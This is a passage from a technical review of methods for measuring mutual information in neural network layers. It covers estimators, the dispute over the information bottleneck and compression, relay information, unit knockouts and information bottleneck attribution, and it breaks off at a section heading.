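In the first hidden layer, step 3 is unnecessary because only that layer's own noise remains, and its entropy has an exact formula.

The method resembles kernel density estimation, but the width is a property of the network and not the researcher's guess. It also comes with a guarantee. For a layer of d units with activity between −1 and 1, the average error, in units of 1.44 bits, is at most

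(8cᵈ + d ln(1 + 1/s²)) / (4√n)

where c is a fixed constant. Four times as many samples halve this bound, while every additional unit multiplies the first term by c. The exponential growth is unavoidable, since any good estimator for this problem needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. More noise makes the estimation easier, so Goldfeld and colleagues sometimes inject more than would be best for the network's accuracy.

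The guarantee covers the worst case and is very conservative in practice. In one experiment, it required 4 billion samples to keep the error below about 1.2 bits. The researchers used 4 million and found that adding more didn't change the result.

### Training a network to estimate a bound

A further family of methods trains a second network, the critic, to distinguish real pairs of input and activity from shuffled ones. The more information the two share, the easier this is. In MINE (mutual information neural estimation), the critic gives each pair a score f, and the estimate is

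I(X;T) ≥ [average of f over real pairs − ln(average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs)] / ln 2

A poor critic gives a low bound, so a difference between two layers may only mean that the critic performs worse on one of them. The bound is also guaranteed only when the averages are exact. If the true information is 20 bits, only about one shuffled pair in a million may resemble a real pair, but the second average depends on those rare pairs. If the sample contains none of them, the estimate can exceed the true value. Lower bounds that reliably avoid this error tend to be far too low. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (Adilova, Geiger and Fischer, 2023) cites a result by McAllester and Stratos that such bounds need a number of samples exponential in the true information.

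InfoNCE gives the critic one activity and K inputs, only one of which produced it. The critic assigns each input a probability. The loss is the average of −log2 of the probability it gave to the right one, and

I(X;T) ≥ log2 K − loss

K is usually the batch size, the number of examples that the critic processes at once. The loss can't be negative, so with a batch of 256 the bound can't exceed 8 bits. A critic that always assigns the right input a probability of one half yields a bound of 7 bits. If one layer carries 9 bits and another carries 30, the estimate may be 8 bits for both. Each doubling of the batch raises this limit by one bit, so measuring 20 bits takes a batch of about a million. The limit isn't a problem for a feature with ten classes, whose entropy is at most 3.32 bits.

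| Estimator | Main cost | Layers it suits | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | One pass through the data | One unit, or a few with wide bins | Too low with wide bins, too high with few samples per cell |
| Kernel density | Distances between all pairs of inputs | Up to tens of units | Depends on the chosen width, and sits near log2 N in wide layers |
| Nearest neighbours | A search for each input's neighbours | A few dimensions, perhaps after compression | Unstable when activities coincide |
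| Noisy network | Many runs of every input | Around ten units | Has a known limit, but the samples needed grow exponentially with width |
| MINE | Training a critic for every layer | Wide layers that share few bits with the input | Unreliable when the true information is high |
| InfoNCE | Training a critic for every layer | Wide layers that share few bits with the input | Too low, and never above log2 of the batch size |

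### Do networks compress their inputs during training?

A controversy over compression shows how much results can depend on the estimator. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good hidden layer keeps the information about the correct label and discards the rest of the input. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tested this in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* by training small tanh networks on 12 binary inputs and dividing each unit's range into 30 equal bins. They used all 4,096 possible inputs, so the overestimation that small samples cause doesn't affect their result.

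Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the training with 50 sets of starting weights. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input for thousands more. They called this second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which updates the weights using a small random part of the data at a time. They also believed that compression was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting. However, when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, compression also removed information about the label, which complicates this explanation.

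However, the true value of I(X;T) in this noiseless network is 12 bits throughout training, so the decline must come from the bins. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the decline and then varied the conditions:

- With ReLU units and 100 equal bins, the information rose and didn't fall again.
- With bins equally spaced in each unit's summed input instead of its output, most layers of the tanh network no longer compressed.
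- With bins as fine as the computer's own precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits.
- With training on the whole data set at every step, which removes the randomness, the tanh network still compressed.

Training usually increases the weights of a tanh network, which eventually reduces the information measured by binning. For example, suppose a single unit computes tanh(wx), where x follows a standard normal distribution, and its output range is divided into 30 equal bins. The two outermost bins contain all outputs beyond about ±0.93. At w = 1, only 9% of outputs land in these two bins, but at w = 10, 87% do. As w grows further, the measured information approaches 1 bit, because nearly all outputs land in these two equally likely bins.

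The ReLU result also depends on the bins. Saxe and colleagues set the bin width from the highest activity reached at any point in training, so a unit's activity spreads over more bins as its weights grow. If they had rescaled the bins to the current range at each epoch, the binned information of a single ReLU unit wouldn't have changed with its weight.

*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* also found no consistent link between compression and generalisation (good performance on new data). Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data overfitted even though they compressed, while some linear networks generalised well without compressing. In another linear network, 70 of the 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task. The layer's information about those 70 inputs rose briefly and then fell, but its total information about the input didn't fall. This is probably the paper's most useful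 result for locating representations, because it shows that a layer can lose information about one feature without its total falling, if it gains information about another.

#### Clustering as the explanation

Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the same tanh network, which makes a real loss of information possible, and they found one. In the three-unit last hidden layer, the information grew until about epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80. As it fell, the activity for inputs of the same class clustered together, and the saturating units pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the available range.

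To check that clustering caused the compression, they trained the network with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing freely. Tight clusters no longer formed, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the network without the penalty, the test loss started to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. A linear version of the network also compressed, so saturation isn't the only cause. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.005 to 0.01 made the compression very mild, although the clusters still formed.

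Goldfeld and colleagues then binned the activity of these noisy networks. The entropy of the binned activity had different values from the mutual information but rose and fell with it. Activity fills fewer bins when it clusters than when it is spread out. They conclude that the earlier studies of noiseless networks had measured clustering. I find no serious alternative to this explanation for the small tanh network, and it also accounts for the effect of changing the bins.

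#### Later studies with other kinds of noise

Adilova and colleagues look for noise that networks already have. Dropout, a common training technique, randomly switches units off. They prove that this doesn't make the information finite for a continuous input, because there is always some chance that every unit stays on, which leaves the layer noiseless. A variant called Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit's activity by a random number close to 1. This makes the information finite under conditions that ReLU networks with ordinary bounded inputs meet.

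They estimated it for two networks that classify handwritten digits and for a ResNet18 that classifies small photographs. Their estimates fell clearly during training, while binning showed no compression. This was the reverse of the small tanh network, where binning had produced the apparent compression. They suggest that either this compression isn't clustering or binning needed more samples.

A falling estimate under Gaussian dropout could also partly reflect larger activity, because the noise grows with the activity. Suppose two inputs produce activities of 1 and 1.5, and the noise is 10% of the activity. The inputs are easy to tell apart. If training adds 10 to both activities, the noise grows to about 1.1 and the inputs become hard to distinguish, although their activities still differ by 0.5. With noise of a fixed size, or bins of a fixed width, the estimate would not change.

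Butakov and colleagues also used Gaussian dropout, in a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. They compressed both the images and each layer's activity to four numbers before estimating the information. The information rose and fell several times, in a pattern that varied between layers, and they found no clear large-scale compression phase. The first switch from rising to falling coincided with a faster drop in the training loss.

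Four numbers may be too few for these digits, which vary in 12 or 13 dimensions according to earlier work that Butakov and colleagues cite. They also used principal components for the layers, so the estimate could fall because the network moved information out of the first four components without losing it.

#### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications*, from a 2025/26 PhD course, still include the two-phase account and also describe three stages for networks that solve physical equations: fitting, diffusion and "total diffusion". The notes identify these stages from the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients, which compares the average update to the weights with its random fluctuation. That ratio doesn't measure I(X;T), and Saxe and colleagues had already observed a similar change in the gradients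 of networks that didn't compress.

A noiseless tanh network does not literally lose information about its inputs as it trains. Nikolaou and colleagues' 2025 proof that ordinary training keeps a language model's representations of different prompts distinct extends this point to much larger networks. Representations do cluster, however, and noise turns that clustering into a measurable loss of information. Whether clustering helps a network generalise remains open. The existing counterexamples make a simple rule unlikely, but they come mostly from small networks.

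### When the measure is the problem

An accurate estimate can still be of little use. During a short research sprint, three researchers wanted to know whether two networks "do the same thing" internally, and they used mutual information between layers to compare them. For layers T1 and T2 they calculated

I(T1;T2) / H(T1,T2)

where the denominator is the total entropy of the two layers together. A ratio of 1 means that each layer determines the other.

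They trained 20 networks to return the first bit of a five-bit sequence, and another 20 to return an arbitrary but fixed answer for each sequence. They expected the second group to be more alike, because memorising a table seemed to leave fewer ways of doing the task. The lowest values were slightly higher in that group, but the graphs were messy, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the result supported their theory. They later regretted starting experiments before working out what the theory predicted. They had also chosen several thresholds more or less arbitrarily, such as the error at which training counts as complete.

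A deeper problem was that the measure could not distinguish a network that copies a bit from one that has memorised a table if the layers being compared both kept all the inputs apart. It counted two activities as equal only if their average difference per unit was below about 0.00001, so a very small difference was enough to keep two inputs apart. There are only 32 five-bit sequences, and a layer that keeps them all apart carries the maximum of 5 bits. The ratio for any two such layers is 1 because each layer determines the input and the input determines the other layer.

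Averaging over all pairs of layers made the problem worse. If one layer of a network carries 5 bits and another carries 1 bit, comparing the network with itself gives ratios of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, which average only 0.6. The researchers had noticed that a network didn't get the top score against itself. Noise on a meaningful scale would at least have made the ratio depend on how the layers arrange their inputs. Measuring the information about a named feature, such as the first bit, would have been more direct.

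### A checklist of controls

1. **Sweep the noise level.** Start well below the typical spread of a unit's activity and go up to about the same size. With binning, vary the width of the bins instead. If two layers change places along the way, report the scale at which each carries more information, since neither carries more in general.

2. **Shuffle the pairs.** The shuffling test that Ince and colleagues apply to large tables also reveals the bias of a single estimate. Use the shuffled values as a threshold and don't simply subtract them, because the bias is different when a unit really depends on the feature. If X is the whole input and each input occurs only once, shuffling doesn't change a binned estimate at all. The test then needs several noisy runs per input, with the individual runs shuffled between inputs.

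3. **Test an untrained network.** Use the same design with random weights, and match the scale of its activity to that of the trained network. In the experiments of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, early layers with random weights already kept most of the information about both the input and the label. A high value in a trained layer is therefore weak evidence that training put a representation there.

4. **Vary the sample size.** Repeat the estimate with a quarter of the data, half of it and all of it. In the example with 10 classes and 30 bins, the excess is 0.75 bits with 250 samples, 0.19 with 1,000 and 0.05 with 4,000. If an estimate of I(X;T) grows by one bit every time the data set doubles, it is following log2 N.

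5. **Validate on a case with a known answer.** Two bell-curve variables with a correlation of 0.968 share 2 bits. Convert them reversibly into artificial data with as many dimensions and samples as the real activity, then run the whole procedure on them, including any compression step. Repeat this with no correlation and with the highest information you expect to find. An estimator that gets 2 bits right but returns 5 bits when the answer is 10 can't be trusted to rank layers that carry about 10 bits.

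## Finding the set of units that passes the information on, and testing it

Even a perfect estimator can mislead a researcher who applies it to one unit at a time. Suppose a block is equally likely to be large or small. Unit 1 holds a random bit unrelated to the size. Unit 2 holds the same bit if the block is small and the opposite bit if it is large. Each unit alone shares 0 bits with the size, but the pair shares 1 bit, because comparing the two values reveals the size. This is an XOR code, and a researcher who ranked units by their individual information would dismiss both.

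Copies cause the opposite mistake. If two units both copy the size, each carries 1 bit and so does the pair. The network loses no information if it loses only one of them, so a researcher who tests them separately might conclude that the network needs neither.

XOR codes also appear in evolved networks. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, evolved Markov Brains to repeat a stream of random bits from memory. Each network had eight memory units and five outputs, which had to show the bits from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. A perfect network evolved in 100 of 250 runs. In some of these networks, each output's bit was held in a single memory unit. In another, units 2 and 7 together held the bit for the last output, and neither alone shared any information with it. Bohm and colleagues compare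 this to a one-time pad, a cipher in which neither the key nor the coded message reveals anything without the other. Another network needed three units for one of its outputs.

The search for the smallest set of units that predicts a feature starts with single units, then moves to pairs, and so on. Eight units form only 255 sets, so every set could be tested.

### Redundancy and synergy

Information about a feature is redundant if either of two units could supply it alone, and synergistic if only the two together can. Partial information decomposition splits what two units T1 and T2 carry about a feature F into four parts:

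I(T1,T2;F) = redundant + unique to T1 + unique to T2 + synergistic

A researcher can measure three quantities. I(T1,T2;F) is the sum of all four parts, I(T1;F) is the redundant part plus the part unique to T1, and I(T2;F) is the redundant part plus the part unique to T2. Three equations can't determine four unknowns. They determine only a difference:

I(T1;F) + I(T2;F) − I(T1,T2;F) = redundant − synergistic

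Xu and colleagues used this difference to measure redundancy in the face experiment, so their measure can be negative. For the AND gate with random inputs, synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits, but the redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits.

To settle the value, the researcher has to add one of several competing definitions of redundancy. Bohm and colleagues avoid the decomposition because they consider its underlying definition of information flawed. The number of parts is also a practical obstacle. With three units, some information may be available either from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 together, and each such combination is a separate part. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations*, count 7,579 parts for five units and over 7.8 million for six.

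Ehrlich and colleagues summarize all these parts as the average number of units that an observer has to read together to obtain a piece of information. The average is 1 for a code with a dedicated unit for each class. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, it fell during training and from one hidden layer to the next, so the digit became easier to read from few units. But the average doesn't identify those units.

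### Relay information

Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami proposed a measure for this purpose in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*. They divide a hidden layer into a chosen set of units, A, and the remaining units, B. If D is the digit in the image and Y is the network's answer, the relay information of A is

I(D;Y;A|B) = I(D;Y|B) − I(D;Y|A,B)

The first term on the right is the information that the digit and the answer share once B is known. The second is what they still share once A is known as well. In a network with one hidden layer, A and B together determine the answer, so the second term is zero and the relay information of A equals the first term, I(D;Y|B).

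D is the digit label, not the image, so the relay information can't exceed 3.32 bits. The method therefore looks for units that pass on the identity of the digit, not units that represent the slant of the handwriting or the thickness of the stroke. To study one digit at a time, Hintze and Adami replace D with a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the image shows a 7, and do the same with the network's answer. The maximum is then about 0.47 bits.

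They condition on B because an idle unit may copy a unit that helps produce the answer. The copy shares information with both the digit and the answer even though it has no influence. Conditioning on B removes any information that the idle units in B also carry.

However, conditioning on B can hide the unit that determines the answer. Suppose the digit is either 0 or 1, and units 1 and 2 both copy it, but only unit 1 affects the answer. If unit 2 is in B, B already reveals the digit, so the relay information of unit 1 is zero. A low value therefore means that other units carry the same information, not that the network ignores the unit. Conditioning clearly helps with an XOR code, where each unit of the pair carries no information alone but has a relay information of 1 bit when the other is in B.

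### Removing units one at a time

Testing every possible set takes too long in all but small layers, so Hintze and Adami use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead:

1. Put all the hidden units in A and none in B.
2. For each unit in A, calculate the relay information that would remain without it.
3. Move the unit whose removal costs the least to B, permanently.
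4. Repeat until A contains only one unit.

The algorithm produces an order of removal, which gives a candidate for the most informative set of each size. For 20 units, it needs 210 calculations, while testing every set needs 1,048,575. On a desktop computer, it took about 30 seconds instead of 24 hours. Hintze and Adami estimate that a layer of 1,000 units would take about a day, but this covers only the computing time, and estimating the joint entropy of that many units would be a much harder problem.

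They also prove that removing two units loses at least as much information as removing either of them alone. If removing unit 3 loses the least information of any single removal, then removing units 1 and 2 together can't lose less. But the proof doesn't guarantee that removing the unit that loses the least information at each step leads to the best set.

It also concerns a simpler quantity, the plain information between the answer and the units still in A. If A contains two copies of a feature and one moves to B, the plain information stays the same, but the relay information of the remaining copy drops to zero. The published pseudocode conditions only on units removed in earlier rounds, which delays this drop by one round but doesn't prevent it.

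Redundancy can make the algorithm keep more units than necessary, even with the plain quantity. Hintze and Adami describe a layer in which a group of three units and a separate group of two both carry all the information. Removing any one of the five loses no information. But if the algorithm happens to remove one of the two, the remaining one is no longer enough, and the algorithm has to keep the whole group of three. It could follow every tied option in parallel, but that would take much more computation. Hintze and Adami didn't pursue this because they expected redundant groups to be rare, though their own results for an ordinary network make that doubtful.

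### A test with a known answer

To check the method, Hintze and Adami built a network in which they knew what each unit did. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units and one output, to distinguish one digit from the other nine. They then merged the ten into one network with 20 hidden units, setting all the weights between the parts to zero, without further training. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with 20 hidden units on all ten digits. The small networks reached 98% accuracy on their own digits, and the ordinary network reached 96%.

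They reduced each unit's activity to two values by splitting it into two clusters. Splitting at the median would have given every unit one bit of entropy, even a unit that changes only for a few images. Twenty units with two values each have over a million joint states, far too many for 60,000 images to cover. But the layer used very few of them, and its entropy was about 3.32 bits, the same as that of the digit labels. This makes the estimates more trustworthy. With activity rounded to two values, A and B no longer fully determine the answer, so the shorter formula for relay information holds only approximately.

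Each unit received two scores for each digit:

- Its importance is the total information lost in the greedy removal up to and including that unit. A running total is necessary because removing one half of an XOR pair loses everything, and the other half then seems to cost nothing.
- Its essentiality is the information lost when that unit alone leaves the full layer.

In the merged network, both scores identified the correct pair of units for each digit, apart from some noise. They differed on one other unit, which seemed important for the digit 1 but was not essential. In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread over many units in no visible pattern, and many units with high importance were not essential. Hintze and Adami take this as a sign of redundancy. But the importance score is a running total, so the units removed last normally get the highest scores, even if the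 order of removal is nearly arbitrary.

Hintze and Adami also tested all of the roughly one million possible sets. Fewer than 0.9% carried more information than the greedy choice. That is a good result for so fast a method, although up to about 9,000 sets may have carried more information.

#### Disabling the selected units

High relay information doesn't prove that the network relies on a set of units, so Hintze and Adami disabled the sets and recorded the effect on each digit. They set the activity to zero, as the closest equivalent to deleting a unit. They also considered random values, but those would still travel on to the output, so the unit wouldn't be disabled. If they used a constant such as 1, the knockout would change nothing in a unit that is always close to 1 anyway, and the unit would seem to have no function.

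Large sets relay more information than small ones, and disabling them does more damage. To separate the effects of size and relay information, Hintze and Adami fitted the damage to both. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the merged network and at least 45% in the ordinary one, and it predicted the damage much better than size did. The sets are all drawn from the same 20 units, so they are not independent, and the very high statistical significance in the paper means little. The difference between the two networks is more informative. Relay information predicts damage best when each function has its own units, which is rarely true of an ordinary trained network.

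### Information that moves between units

In a recurrent network, the activity at each step depends on the activity at the step before, so there is no single hidden layer between the input and the output. In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) solve this by waiting until all the information has entered the network. The input is zero from then on, so any information the network outputs must already be in its recurrent activity. They can then treat the activity at each of these steps as the hidden layer and calculate relay information as before.

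They compared simple recurrent networks (RNNs) with two designs that have gates to control when a stored value changes, the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. Each network had 12 recurrent units and three outputs, and had to learn one of two tasks:

- In the memory task, it had to report three separate bits that it had received from three sensors.
- In the block task, it had to report the size, direction and brightness of a moving block, which required combining several sensors and steps.

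After the last informative input, the network had to wait before answering. The delay was fixed at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps, or chosen at random from that range for each sequence. The researchers trained 20 networks for each combination of design, task and delay, 720 in total, and replaced any network that failed to reach 98% accuracy.

Hintze and colleagues had intended to test the selected units with noise but set them to zero instead, for two reasons. Recurrent units are all connected, so noise in one unit reaches all the others at the next step. The stored values in an LSTM also have no fixed range, so the same noise would affect an LSTM and an RNN differently. In all three designs and both tasks, disabling the units that relayed one feature, such as the block's size, reduced accuracy for that feature more than for the other two. The separation was incomplete because many units relayed more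 than one feature, and disabling large sets reduced accuracy for all three.

To see whether the information stays in the same units, the researchers presented the three bits of the memory task at steps 4, 7 and 10 and repeated the calculation at every step. In the GRU and the LSTM, each bit settled into a set of units within about three steps and stayed there, whereas in the RNN each bit moved from unit to unit.

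The training delay also affected how much the information moved. RNNs trained with random delays kept each bit in place nearly as well as the gated networks did, and the movement was clear only after training with a fixed delay. This makes sense because the output weights are the same at every step. A network that always answers after three steps needs the information in the right units only at the third step, and can pass it through any others on the way. If the answer may be due at any step, the information has to be readable in the same way at every step. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the movement helps explain why RNNs are worse at long delays, and describe it as random diffusion. But a trained RNN follows fixed rules, and all of these networks solved their task, so the movement may be one way of solving it.

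The result means that unit 7 may hold the block's size at step 11 but not at step 12. A knockout has to happen at the same step as the measurement, as it did in this study. Disabling unit 7 for the whole sequence would interfere with any other information that passes through it at other times.

### Why information and knockout can disagree

A network may not need a unit that holds a lot of information, and may depend on one that holds none. An informative unit can be dispensable because of what Bohm and colleagues call coincidental prediction, where a set of units predicts an output perfectly because it mirrors the units that cause the output. Sometimes the network's wiring rules out a set as the cause because the set has no connection to the output. An informative unit can also be dispensable because the information is stored redundantly, and the network may be able to use another copy.

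The second case can arise because a knockout changes more than the information a unit carries. Hintze and Adami point out that disturbing an idle unit can affect the output by accident. Suppose an output switches on when the sum of two units is above 1.5. Unit 1 is 0 or 1 depending on the feature, and unit 2 is always 1, so the output follows the feature perfectly. Unit 2 carries no information because it never changes, but setting it to zero keeps the sum at 1 or below, and the output never switches on. Replacing unit 2 with its average activity would not change the output, because that average is also 1.

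The table shows how the measurements compare for a feature with 1 bit of entropy.

| Unit | Bits it carries alone | Bits it adds to the other units | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only carrier of the feature | 1 | 1 | Function lost |
| One of two copies, where the output works with either | 1 | 0 | None |
| One of two copies, and the only one connected to the output | 1 | 0 | Function lost |
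| A copy with no connection to the output | 1 | 0 | None |
| One half of an XOR pair | 0 | 1 | Function lost |
| A constant unit that the output depends on | 0 | 0 | Function lost |

All the copies have the same values in both information columns, whatever their effect on the output, so measuring their information about the feature more accurately would not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires examining the connections or intervening.

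### Predicting the damage from losing one unit

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, examined how well the bits that a unit adds to the others predict the damage from losing it. For unit j in a layer T, they define its vulnerability as a share of the layer's total information about a feature F:

vj = I(Tj;F|all other units) / I(T;F)

Adding up vj over all units gives the vulnerability of the layer, which is the number of units that a typical piece of information can't do without. They pair this with the layer's redundancy, the number of units that could each supply a typical piece of information alone:

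r = Σ I(Tj;F) / I(T;F)

Three copies of a coin flip have a redundancy of 3 and a vulnerability of 0, while a three-way XOR code has a redundancy of 0 and a vulnerability of 3. If one unit carries the information and the others are unrelated, both values are 1. Neither measure depends on a disputed definition of redundancy, and the number of quantities to calculate grows linearly with the number of units.

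The two measures lose some detail. A layer that stores one bit in an XOR pair and another in two copies scores 1 on both, the same as the layer with a single carrier. Low redundancy also doesn't always mean high vulnerability. If any two of three units reveal the information but no single unit does, both measures are zero.

#### The lesion experiment

Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits. Three of the hidden layers had only five units each. During and after training, the networks rounded every activity at random to one of the two nearest of eight levels, and this rounding was the noise. The researchers treated the training images as the complete set of possible inputs, so they could calculate the information directly instead of estimating it from a sample.

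They then set each of the 150 units in these layers to zero, one at a time, and recorded the loss of accuracy on new images. The rank correlation between a unit's vulnerability and this loss was 0.72 overall, and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the three layers, from earliest to latest. Common measures of importance, such as the size of a unit's weights or how much its activity varies, didn't predict the loss reliably in all three layers.

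The researchers also reduced a layer's vulnerability through training, by switching off one random unit of the layer at each step. The vulnerability fell to roughly a hundredth of its former value, with almost no change in the network's accuracy. Removing a unit from such a layer lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the standard networks. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the vulnerability deliberately and the damage changed with it. But this training also makes the later layers less dependent on any single unit, which would itself reduce the damage.

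#### Lost information and a mismatched reader

Gutknecht and colleagues explain in theory why the prediction can't be perfect. Let the loss be the average of −log2 of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. When unit j is disabled, the loss changes by

vj × I(T;F) + change in mismatch

The first term is the information that no other unit carries. If the unit is removed, no later layer can recover this information, even after retraining. For example, if ten digits are equally common and the removed unit was the only source of 0.5 bits, any network that reads the rest of the layer must have an error rate of at least nearly 6%.

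The mismatch is the extra loss from the later layers not making the best use of the activity they receive. Their weights suit the intact layer, so the mismatch usually grows after a knockout, and it may be the larger of the two terms. If only one of two copies is connected to the output, that copy's vulnerability is zero, and all of the damage from knocking it out comes from the mismatch. Retraining the later layers after the knockout would separate the two terms, since it should remove most of the mismatch but can't restore lost information.

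Vulnerability is less useful in wide layers. Gutknecht and colleagues also analysed a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures of faces, with up to 2,048 units in a layer. In every convolutional layer, the vulnerability was zero up to numerical error. With so many units, no single one adds information about the picture that the others lack, so the measure can't rank them. Relay information has the same weakness when B is large and varied enough to reveal the digit by itself.

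### Ranking the channels of larger image networks

In wide layers, researchers therefore often return to scoring units individually. Issitt, Merino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information*, did this for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using Imagenette2, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They averaged each channel's activity over all image positions, divided the averages into 20 bins, and calculated how much information each channel's binned average carried about the class. In the trained networks, a small share of the channels held much more of this information than the rest, especially in deep layers. In networks with random weights, the information was spread more evenly.

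To test whether these channels matter, Issitt and colleagues added up the single-channel values in each layer and removed the highest-scoring channels until those removed accounted for 30%, 50% or 70% of the total. As controls, they removed the same number of random or lowest-scoring channels. Removing the most informative channels did the most damage in all three networks. The result was similar when they scaled up the remaining activity to restore the layer's overall strength, so the damage wasn't just due to a weaker signal.

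They also ranked the channels by their information about one class at a time. In VGG-16, this gave the following losses of accuracy for the class concerned:

| Share of the information removed | Typical number of channels | Loss with the most informative channels | Loss with random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 to 8 | 1.5 to 2% | 0.1 to 0.3% |
| 10% | 14 to 16 | About twice as much | Still minimal |
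| 30% | Not stated | 7 to 19% for the most affected classes | 0.5 to 1% |

The random controls make this good evidence that the ranking finds channels the network uses. The evidence that each class has its own specialized channels is weaker, because Issitt and colleagues describe scoring only the targeted class in each test. A table of losses for all ten classes would show more directly how selective the damage is.

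They also moved the most informative channels from one trained network into another with the same design but different starting weights. Accuracy fell every time, by about as much as when they moved random or uninformative channels. This is expected, because the next layer's weights had adapted to different inputs. A channel's activity carries information about the class, but the channel's function also depends on how the rest of the network uses that activity.

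In a last test, they compared sets of channels that carried overlapping information with sets that overlapped as little as possible. Removing a small overlapping set did relatively little harm, presumably because other channels carried the same information. Removing a large overlapping set did more harm than removing a set with little overlap. They matched the sets by adding up single-channel values, which counts shared information more than once and misses information that channels carry only in combination. A set with 30% of the total could therefore hold almost all of the layer's information about the class, or almost none that is missing from the other channels.

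## Adding noise to a hidden layer to attribute a decision to the input

The channel rankings of Issitt and colleagues show which units a network relies on across thousands of images, but not why it labelled one photograph a monkey. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduces information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which explains a single decision by replacing as much of a hidden layer's activity as possible with noise while keeping the label. The remaining activity shows which parts of the image were enough for the decision.

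This is a different question from how much information a layer carries about its input. A layer may carry equally detailed information about a monkey, a tree and the sky, but if the monkey's face is enough to determine the label, IBA can still assign zero bits to the tree and the sky. Guan and colleagues' learned noise levels don't make this distinction, because they preserve the layer's activity whether or not the decision depends on it.

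### The procedure

1. Choose a hidden layer and estimate each unit's mean and standard deviation over many images.
2. Give each unit a mixing weight k between 0 and 1, and replace its activity R with

   Z = kR + (1 − k)e

   where e is Gaussian noise with the unit's own mean and standard deviation. At k = 1 the activity passes unchanged, and at k = 0 only noise passes.
3. Start with every k at about 0.993, so that the network works almost normally. Then adjust the weights k by gradient descent to minimise

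   L = −ln p(label|Z) + β · (total information cost)

The first term keeps the label probable, the second penalizes every bit that passes, and the constant β sets the balance between them. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Add up the final penalties of all channels at each position, and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image.

Schulz and colleagues take ten optimisation steps for each image, and each step uses ten copies with different noise. They also blur the mixing weights across neighbouring positions. Without the blur, the map breaks up into a grid because the network's pooling steps skip some positions.

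The noise has the unit's usual mean because later layers may depend on that value. In the example of the constant unit, knocking out the unit disabled the output for this reason.

### What one unit costs

Rescale a unit's activity to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call the result r. For a given r, the rescaled Z follows a bell curve with mean kr and standard deviation 1 − k. If none of the activity passed, Z would follow the standard bell curve. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two curves, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In bits, it is

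cost = log2[1/(1 − k)] + [(1 − k)² + k²r² − 1] / (2 ln 2)

For r = 1 and k = 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 bits. At k = 0 both terms are zero, so the total is zero. As k approaches 1, the total grows without limit, like the mutual information in a noiseless network. The total is also larger for unusual activity: at k = 0.5, it is 0.46 bits for a unit at its mean and 2.08 bits for a unit three standard deviations above its mean.

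The average cost over many images is an upper bound on the mutual information I(R;Z). An exact calculation would compare each bell curve with P(Z), the actual distribution of Z over all images. That distribution is intractable, so Schulz and colleagues use the standard bell curve Q(Z) instead. The substitution gives

average cost = I(R;Z) + KL divergence of P(Z) from Q(Z)

and a KL divergence can't be negative. Suppose r follows a bell curve and k is 0.5 for every image. Signal and noise are then equally strong, so the true information is 0.50 bits, as in the Gaussian channel. The average cost is 0.64 bits. The extra 0.14 bits arise because Z really has a variance of 0.5, while Q(Z) has a variance of 1.

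The method also treats all units as independent. If two units always have the same activity and receive separate noise at k = 0.5, the method assigns them a total of 1.28 bits on average, but together they pass on only 0.79 bits. In a layer with many similar units, the total can be far too high.

### What a score near zero guarantees

In one photograph, Schulz and colleagues find up to 3 bits per pixel on the faces of monkeys and almost none on a tree. They conclude that the network can predict the correct class without the tree. Their argument relies on these values being upper bounds on the information that passes through. Where the value is zero, only noise passes, and the network still predicts the correct class.

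They add that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. If the tree is also evidence for "monkey", IBA can discard it because the faces are enough. In a picture with several monkeys, it may discard some of them for the same reason. A zero therefore means that the network could have done without the region, not necessarily that it ignored it.

Three further limits follow from the method:

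- The guarantee applies to scores of exactly zero. A region of 5,000 pixels with 0.01 bits each adds up to 50 bits, while fewer than 10 bits are enough to name one of 1,000 classes.
- The scores belong to positions in the hidden layer. A unit there responds to a whole patch of the image, so pixels of the tree can influence units whose position falls on the monkey.
- The label has to survive the noise. If β is too large, the optimiser gives up the label to save bits, and the zeros prove nothing.

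The optimiser can also change the decision it is supposed to explain. ResNet-50 normally labels 76.0% of the images correctly, but with the fitted noise it labelled 98.4% correctly. The loss uses the correct label, so the optimiser also removes evidence for other labels. For many of the images that ResNet-50 had mislabelled, the map shows what would have been enough for the correct label. A researcher investigating an error would need to put the network's own answer into the loss instead.

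#### Finding the rest of the evidence

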